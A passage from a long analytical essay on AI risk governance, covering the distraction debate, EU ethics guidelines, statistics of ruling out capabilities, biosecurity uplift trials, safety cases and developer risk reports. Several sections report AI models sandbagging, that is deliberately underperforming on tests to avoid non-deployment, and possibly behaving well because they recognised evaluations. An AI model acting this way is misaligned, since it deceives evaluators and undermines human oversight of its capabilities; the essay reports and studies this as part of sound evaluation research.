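The remaining charge is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people already harmed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this into two claims. The first is that such talk has effects like more hype, more investment and a bigger role for technology executives, and the second is that those effects distract from current harms. The paper questions both, arguing that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and that more investment need not mean less work on current harms. But it concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people. That concession is relevant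 to threshold policies, which began as self-regulation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

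Participants in the main groups saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses.

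The table shows how much the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would support the distraction claim. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted for multiple tests. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
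| The same, from 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second study supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had every participant rate every statement. The third study had no British participants, so it is not perfectly comparable with the second. As intended, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Participants in the third study still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

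This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but it does not show what happens after years of such coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

The experiments also can't show what happens to budgets or laws. A participant can rate both kinds of risk higher, but a research funder can't spend the same grant on both. To test whether talk of catastrophe diverts resources, researchers would need records of grants, regulators' staff or parliamentary time, and an estimate of what would have happened without that talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still treats the question as contested and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas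 can make documented harms less visible.

Recent laws do not consistently prioritize either present harms or catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 covers only catastrophes. EU legislators postponed the duties for hiring tools while those for the most capable general-purpose models went ahead. However, they attributed the postponement to late standards, and the same amendment banned nudification apps.

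Campaigners have their own reason to address present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health.

### How the red lines left the EU guidelines

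People who focus on catastrophic risks object that lists of trustworthy AI properties give all concerns equal weight, let developers trade one property against another, and never require anyone to stop. The drafting of the EU's 2019 guidelines is the best-documented case.

The EU's expert group on AI, the AI HLEG, published a draft in December 2018 that listed ten requirements in alphabetical order to stress that they were equally important. Accessible design therefore came third and safety ninth. Equal importance can simply mean that a developer may not skip any of the requirements. The draft allowed for differences between industries, but it gave no ranking for cases where two requirements conflict.

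The draft also had a section on "critical concerns", including covert AI systems, mass scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons. It ended with possible longer-term dangers, such as an AI that improves itself without supervision and stops sharing human values. The group argued that such risks deserved attention because they could cause very great harm, even if they were very unlikely. Its members had not agreed on how serious either set of concerns was, and asked the public for comments.

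Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. He worked on them with Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members for *No red lines*, report that the two held workshops and proposed several red lines, covering research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that hides what it is. Metzinger said industry representatives then pushed to delete the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

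In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 company representatives and only four philosophers among the 52 experts. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, half the group, by including lobbying associations. Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant keeping an ethical debate going to delay or prevent laws.

In a newspaper commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he also argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

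Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gives the best reply. She coordinated the group that wrote the guidelines from within the European Commission. The members adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, and none did. The guidelines also treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. If a developer can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form".

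Metzinger therefore overstated his case when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document contained no non-negotiable principles. But consensus also makes it easier for a determined group to get a phrase removed. Under the clause on trade-offs, developers judge what is acceptable, whereas a red line would have prohibited citizen scoring.

The group cut the passage on long-term risks to a footnote, and industry pressure does not explain why. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. Smuha recalls that members argued about artificial general intelligence until the last hour of their last meeting, and that their opinions often did not divide by stakeholder group. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out, wrote in *The European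 Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

Most of the red lines concerned practices that were already possible in 2019, so the episode is better evidence of a conflict between bans and balancing than of one between catastrophic and present harms.

Smuha also points out that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines. Recommendations on binding law belonged in the group's second report, which appeared in June 2019 and called for exploring regulation of the critical concerns. Ten months later, two ethicists from the group still complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts (Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*).

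The AI Act later turned some of the red lines into law. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It does not cover military systems, including autonomous weapons, and no provision bans building a model because of its potential capabilities.

Some people still want such limits. In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, former heads of state and Nobel laureates called for an international agreement on red lines for AI. According to Europe.Table's *Red lines for AI* (2025), they wanted it to build on and enforce existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. Threshold policies alone would not establish these red lines. For example, OpenAI released Astra after placing it at the highest level of its own policy, because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Anyone who thinks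 certain systems should never exist has reason to be dissatisfied with both kinds of rule.

### Small harms that build up to a catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) rejects the choice between present and existential risks. Under its decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes extinction or permanent collapse in one abrupt event. Under its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock it might once have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had already suggested ways existing AI could affect other sources of existential risk.

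Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have given hackers new ways in. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people stop trusting official information, and governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

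This could happen without any single model becoming more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an attack has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and that a healthy society would fail to recover from one in 1,000 of them. The yearly risk of collapse is then one in 50,000. If unemployment and distrust raise the failure rate to one in 50, the risk rises twentyfold, to one in 2,500. The attackers' abilities have stayed the same, so a capability threshold would not register the increase.

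One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example shows that shocks can spread quickly, but the world recovered from the pandemic, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She accepts that the complexity is real and says monitoring would have to improve, but she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds, so a regulator could not yet use the theory to decide when to intervene.

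The theory is more useful as an argument against keeping the two kinds of rule apart. Kasirzadeh warns of a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks leave gaps where dangers build up unnoticed. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. Her scenario calls for both kinds of rule, because threshold policies address events like the attack on the grids but not the loss of trust that precedes it.

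Some critics who focus on present harms may still be dissatisfied. The theory makes certain social harms more urgent by linking them to a possible collapse, but a hiring tool that ranks women low would be just as unfair in a society that could easily survive it.

### Facts, values and who decides

Part of the dispute is about facts: how likely a catastrophe is, whether capability tests can warn of one, and whether work on one kind of harm reduces work on another. Experts disagree on these questions too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One worried that people rule it out as impossible. Another wrote that the most pressing current risk was corporations using AI unethically. Better evidence could narrow such disagreements, and the hacking results of 2026 have made it harder to dismiss dangerous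 capabilities as hypothetical.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a government can either stop 1,000 people a year from unfairly losing their jobs or reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second option saves 8,000 lives on average. Someone who counts expected deaths will choose it. Someone else may think that people being wronged now have a stronger claim. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Metzinger's red lines raise the separate moral question of whether some uses of AI are wrong whatever their benefits.

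The two sets of critics agree most about who should decide. Gebru and her co-authors wanted regulators to hold companies to account, and Metzinger wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". Both positions are arguments against letting a developer define danger, test for it and judge its own safeguards.

Democratic control would still leave open which public gets a say. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords considered fears for humanity's survival exaggerated, although it could not rule out catastrophe. The article argues that neither the Lords' focus on immediate harms nor the debate about utopia and dystopia adequately describes the dangers for the global South. It cites Kenya, where misinformation was already a serious problem before large language models. Kenyans can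 use the same chatbots as Californians and Europeans, but they had no vote on SB 53 or the AI Act.

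## Proving a property and ruling out a capability

A provider with enough old applications can measure its hiring tool's accuracy in an afternoon. A chatbot developer could test for a year and still not show, to the same standard, that nobody can use the model to make a pathogen. This is mostly because the two claims differ in logical form.

A property claim usually concerns an average over stated conditions, for example that the tool's predictions are right for 92% of warehouse applicants. A few wrong predictions don't refute it, and a tester can estimate the figure from a sample. To rule out a capability, a developer has to claim that no prompt, tool or user could get the model to do something, and a single success refutes that. Once Astra had produced a working attack on a real browser, OpenAI knew the model could do it, even if a hundred attacks on other browsers failed. If the first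 hundred attempts had failed, OpenAI would have learned only that those attempts did not work.

### What 300 failures leave open

Suppose the hiring tool is right in 920 of 1,000 test cases. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or about 1.7 percentage points, so the true accuracy probably lies between 90.3% and 93.7%. Quadrupling the number of cases would halve the margin. The calculation assumes the test cases are a random sample of the applicants the tool will rank.

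Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a chatbot, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − p)^300. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the highest success rate that fits the result at the usual 95% confidence level. For any large test without a success, dividing three by the number of attempts closely approximates this upper limit.

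| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes this still allows in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A 1% failure rate would be excellent for many properties, but an attacker may need only one success. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If the true success rate were one in 1,000, a test of 300 attempts would find none 74% of the time. A test of 30,000 attempts is fairly easy to run with automated prompts but not feasible with people in a laboratory.

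The attempts also have to be independent. If testers took ten ideas and reworded each one 30 times, their 300 failures would be closer to ten independent failures, for which the upper bound is 26%. Attackers differ from a random sample of testers because they learn from their failures and share what works, so their success rate can jump after the first success.

### Elicitation and deliberate underperformance

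The 1% bound applies only to the prompts, tools and extra training that testers used to elicit the capability. If attempts with plain prompts succeed 0.5% of the time and somebody later builds a tool that raises the rate to 5%, the expected number of successes in 10,000 attempts rises from 50 to 500. The original results are still accurate for plain prompts, but they no longer describe what people can do with the model.

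*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that software built around a language model can give the system abilities that the bare model lacks, and can get help from the model that it would otherwise refuse to give. The review describes one system of this kind that planned gene-editing experiments, which junior researchers then carried out successfully. Further training can have the same effect. A developer controls who may retrain a model kept on its own servers, but anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public.

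Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, required staff to consider retesting a model in full once six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had built up, even if the model itself had not changed. Anthropic measured the improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much they added. The tests had to show only that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Evidence could support that claim, but it is much weaker than saying that nobody could ever get the model to reach the threshold.

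A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it they would not deploy it if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that instruction, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied the motive, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but not that models commonly do.

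More attempts reduce random error but do not correct for sandbagging. If a model is failing deliberately, 30,000 failures are no better evidence of inability than 300, so testers would need a separate way to detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform in certain conditions and mixed them with decoys to test another team's detection methods. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test to distinguish deliberate failure from inability using the pattern of results alone, though only in a highly simplified setting.

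### Where the two kinds of proof meet

Property lists also contain universal claims, so the contrast between averages and universal claims is too simple. Robustness is the clearest example. A provider might promise that no change of font or layout in a CV will alter an applicant's rank. Testing a thousand CVs without finding a change would not prove this, because the next CV could still refute it. Providers can avoid the difficulty by reporting an average, such as the share of altered CVs that keep their rank. But the average does not show whether any alteration works, which a security expert would want to know because an applicant who wants to cheat will look for one that does.

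Some capability thresholds concern averages. Whether a model gives novices "significant help" with a weapon depends on how what people achieve with the model compares with what they achieve without it. One novice who succeeds with the model proves very little, since that person might have succeeded with a textbook, so researchers need two groups of people and enough successes to compare. By contrast, one success is enough to show that a model can write a working attack on a browser.

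Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer also has to prove a property. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". This is again a claim that attackers will fail, so the earlier arithmetic applies. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds, the success rate could still be 1%.

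But the developer is in a better position than before, because it can limit the number of attempts. Someone with a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. If the developer closes accounts after five suspicious requests, the chance falls to about 5% per account. The developer can also see failed attempts, fix weaknesses, and make it harder to open a second account. These measures don't help once someone has stolen the weights, which is why the 2025 policy required the developer to show separately that the weights were secure against non-state attackers.

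### The zone of ambiguity in biology

For several years, developers could rule out dangerous capabilities with little effort by testing for an easier skill that the dangerous task would require. A model that couldn't answer an expert's questions about a failed experiment was unlikely to guide a novice through an experiment, so a low score was good evidence of safety. Anthropic's 2025 policy took the same approach to automated research. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, the company considered it safe to assume that the model could not replace a researcher.

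A model that fails the easier test probably can't do the harder task, but if it passes, the developer loses its evidence of safety and gains little evidence of danger. METR (2026) says this happened in biology in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Anthropic calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. The company sought better evidence, including from an extensive laboratory trial it supported, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies ended.

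Quick tests settle so little partly because they cover only some of the steps in a threat model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat the chance of a successful attack as the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an attack has four steps. A novice has a one-in-two chance at the first, which involves finding information, and a one-in-ten chance at each of the other three, which involve practical work. The novice's chance of completing all four is one in 2,000. A model that makes the first step certain only doubles this, to one in 1,000. If the model also doubles the chance at each of the other steps, the overall chance rises to one in 125.

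A high score on virology questions is mostly evidence about informational steps and much weaker evidence about practical ones. Anterola and colleagues warn that this limitation should not reassure anyone for long, because laboratory automation and specialised design software are making some of the practical steps easier. They add that sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to check the estimated chance at each step against experience, so those estimates remain expert opinion. Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to compare a model's predictions with what happens. Anterola and colleagues propose a numerical method for cyber risk but conclude that the evidence in biology is too thin to set a common minimum threshold.

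The wording of the thresholds adds to the ambiguity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, found that the member companies' policies all refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and that developers have to judge how much that is. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already met the literal wording of its threshold for new weapons, although it did not think they posed the risk the threshold was meant to capture. It has since rewritten that threshold.

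Anthropic's policy in 2025 also required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Such a rule makes the lack of proof less dangerous, because uncertainty leads to more protection. OpenAI applied similar caution to Astra. However, Anthropic found that the approach had a political drawback, because a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking competitors and governments to act.

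Tests for automated research are in a similar position. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had passed most of the company's fixed tests of autonomy by early 2026. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's junior researchers. The respondents know the work well, but they are a small sample, and their judgments are hardly independent because they work at the same company and use the same model.

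### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps by giving it to some people and not to others. Such trials were rare until recently. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists only one trial, in which Anthropic gave two groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

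The largest published trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. The staff who assessed their work did not know who was in which group. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks.

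| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

On the main measure, the models made no detectable difference. Participants with AI did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

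The trial's finding of no significant difference is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not reliably detect moderate effects. If AI had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a real and worrying difference. The upper end of the range, 2.62, is more useful to a developer that wants to rule out a capability. However, no trial can establish whether a 2.6-fold increase would count as "significant help" until somebody sets a figure for that term.

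The trial still led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to METR. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, so forecasters overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

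*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) supports a less comforting interpretation. It reanalyses participants' records from one task for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. The task began with choosing materials, which required only computer work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, and since only 12 of them went on to succeed, lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

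The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Some of the missing uplift may therefore reflect the limits of 2025 models rather than a lasting barrier of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues admit that people who chose the wrong materials might have failed later anyway, so 41% is a best case. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that biosecurity experts rely too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience to keep people safe.

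Other trials have involved no laboratory work and asked people only to answer questions or write plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one with 57 novices. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 could program and did longer coding tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

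A trial at Amazon comes closest to a numerical threshold. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people write attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some worked without the company's unreleased model, some had it from the start, and some wrote a plan without it and revised that plan with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

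The team had decided beforehand that help would count as "material" only if, on at least one measure of quality, both new and revised plans showed a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this test, although experts rated 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones as containing expert-level instruction.

A fixed criterion stops a developer from explaining away an awkward result. Amazon responded to this one by adding training data and updating its content filters, and in a second round of tests the model no longer exceeded the limits. However, the criterion is better at avoiding false alarms than at ruling out danger. If the model had improved every biological plan by 9% of the scale, the result would still have been "no material uplift". Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses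 about what would have happened.

Small trials can be almost uninformative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without science backgrounds had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Half used a pre-launch version of Beam, and half used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. With two Kimi users above zero, at least eight Beam users would have had to score above zero for a standard test to find a significant difference in that share. The report acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant. The trial also compared Beam with another recent model rather than a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021.

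Trials with experts matter more for the higher thresholds, which concern new weapons. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, experts' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the limit of 2 that the company had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. It gave no margins of error for these small samples, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues add that Opus 4.6 may have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

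### Slow trials and fast releases

Even a large, well-run trial has trouble keeping up with new models. Four frontier models came out during the 2025 laboratory trial. METR says the work took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found the same problem in medicine. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review).

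METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quick tests for the releases in between. If a trial showed that a model was more helpful than the quick tests had suggested, the developer could tighten its safeguards. This is sensible for a model on the developer's own servers if a few months of extra risk are tolerable. It doesn't work for public weights, because nobody can recall them. METR also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good classifiers take months to develop.

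Developers are devising harder quick tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Unpublished results are a good choice because the model can't have seen them in training, but 21 is a small sample. If the questions were yes-or-no and the model got 70% right, the margin of error would be about 20 points. MCNAIR, in a review of Anthropic's biology assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, called for new tests for the expert-level threshold and more trials with people.

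### From fixed tests to a safety case

When no single test can settle the question, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer starts with the conclusion and works down to the evidence. For a chatbot, the conclusion might be that offering it to the public with certain filters and account checks doesn't materially raise the chance of a biological attack. The developer would then have to argue that the model gives novices too little help to matter, or that the filters block that help. It would also have to show that thieves are unlikely to obtain the weights and that staff would notice if a safeguard failed. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a trial, an attempt to defeat the filters, or a security audit.

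Anthropic's 2025 policy called for something similar, an "affirmative case", if a model became able to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level, with evidence about the model's abilities, alignment and safeguards. In February 2026 the company moved further in this direction with Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. These are meant to explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, and to assess the overall risk.

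A safety case can support a decision while the capability question is still open. Suppose reviewers think there is a 30% chance that the model could give a novice dangerous help, and a 10% chance that the filters would fail to block it. If the two are independent, there is a 3% chance of both. A developer in the zone of ambiguity can therefore make a reasonable argument for release without proving that the model lacks the capability, but the argument has to rely more on safeguards, which the developer can test and monitor.

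However, the two errors may be related. A method that brings out hidden abilities may also get past the filters, and a threat model that overlooks a type of attack will weaken both the capability tests and the filters. Long arguments can be weak even when their errors are unrelated. If a case depends on four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four hold is only 81%.

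A claim can also be false for reasons that no capability test would reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. These figures don't show whether anyone sought help with a weapon, but an argument that the classifiers blocked dangerous requests would have been wrong for all of that traffic, even if the classifiers had been perfect. A good safety case would include the claim that the classifiers cover every route to the model, which would at least give somebody a reason to check.

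A safety case still requires judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The developer chooses which threats to include and how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and it usually wants to release the model. The format lets other people see which claim they disagree with. It also allows the conclusion to change without a new test score. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

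The conclusion also applies only to the setting the argument assumes. Anterola and colleagues represent the setting with a multiplier, which is 1 when the public can use a model through its developer's servers, less than 1 when only vetted users can, and possibly more than 1 when the weights are public. A developer that published its chatbot's weights would need a new safety case, because anyone could run the model without the filters. A claim that novices could not get enough help from the model would then have to hold for every tool and round of training that somebody might add later.

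## Who checks the evidence and what follows from it

A company that writes a safety case usually also decides whether the case is good enough. From December 2027, sellers of high-risk software in the EU must show that their products meet the AI Act's requirements, but most of them may also do the checking themselves.

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Providers must complete a conformity assessment before they put a high-risk system on the market, and Article 43 of the Act gives them two main routes. Under the first, internal control, the provider checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark. Under the second, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products) examines the provider's documents and quality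 management, and can run its own tests.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under those laws, often a notified body |

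So nobody outside the company has to examine the hiring tool before employers start using it. A national authority can examine it later, and the provider must keep its documentation for ten years so that the authority can compare the declaration with the evidence. If the tool does not comply, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. A large firm also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with sales of €1 billion, the maximum would be €30 million.

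Checking a hiring tool after it is sold is defensible because an authority can still study its rankings and make the provider fix them, though this may be too late for applicants who have already been turned down. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, a check after release could come too late to protect anyone. Threshold policies therefore call for a check before release, but the developer usually does it.

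### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has promised Risk Reports since February 2026. Each report covers the company's public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each threat model, Anthropic sets out its evidence and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and discusses whether it has crossed a threshold. It also has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

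Anthropic's own experts write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A marginal risk argument is the claim that a company's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

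Anthropic must get a report externally reviewed only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the company has cut so much from the public version that an outsider could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A model that crossed only the threshold for new biological weapons would not require a review, however much the company had cut.

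The Trust can also request a review at any time. The Next Web reports that the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one next time.

The terms of a compulsory review are fairly strong. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

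The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section for Claude, the company's own model, to review the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find weak steps in the reasoning, but its review is not independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic has invited outside reviews before its policy required them. In March, METR (2026) assessed the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. METR was mainly concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

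In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. It thought Anthropic's survey of 16 staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

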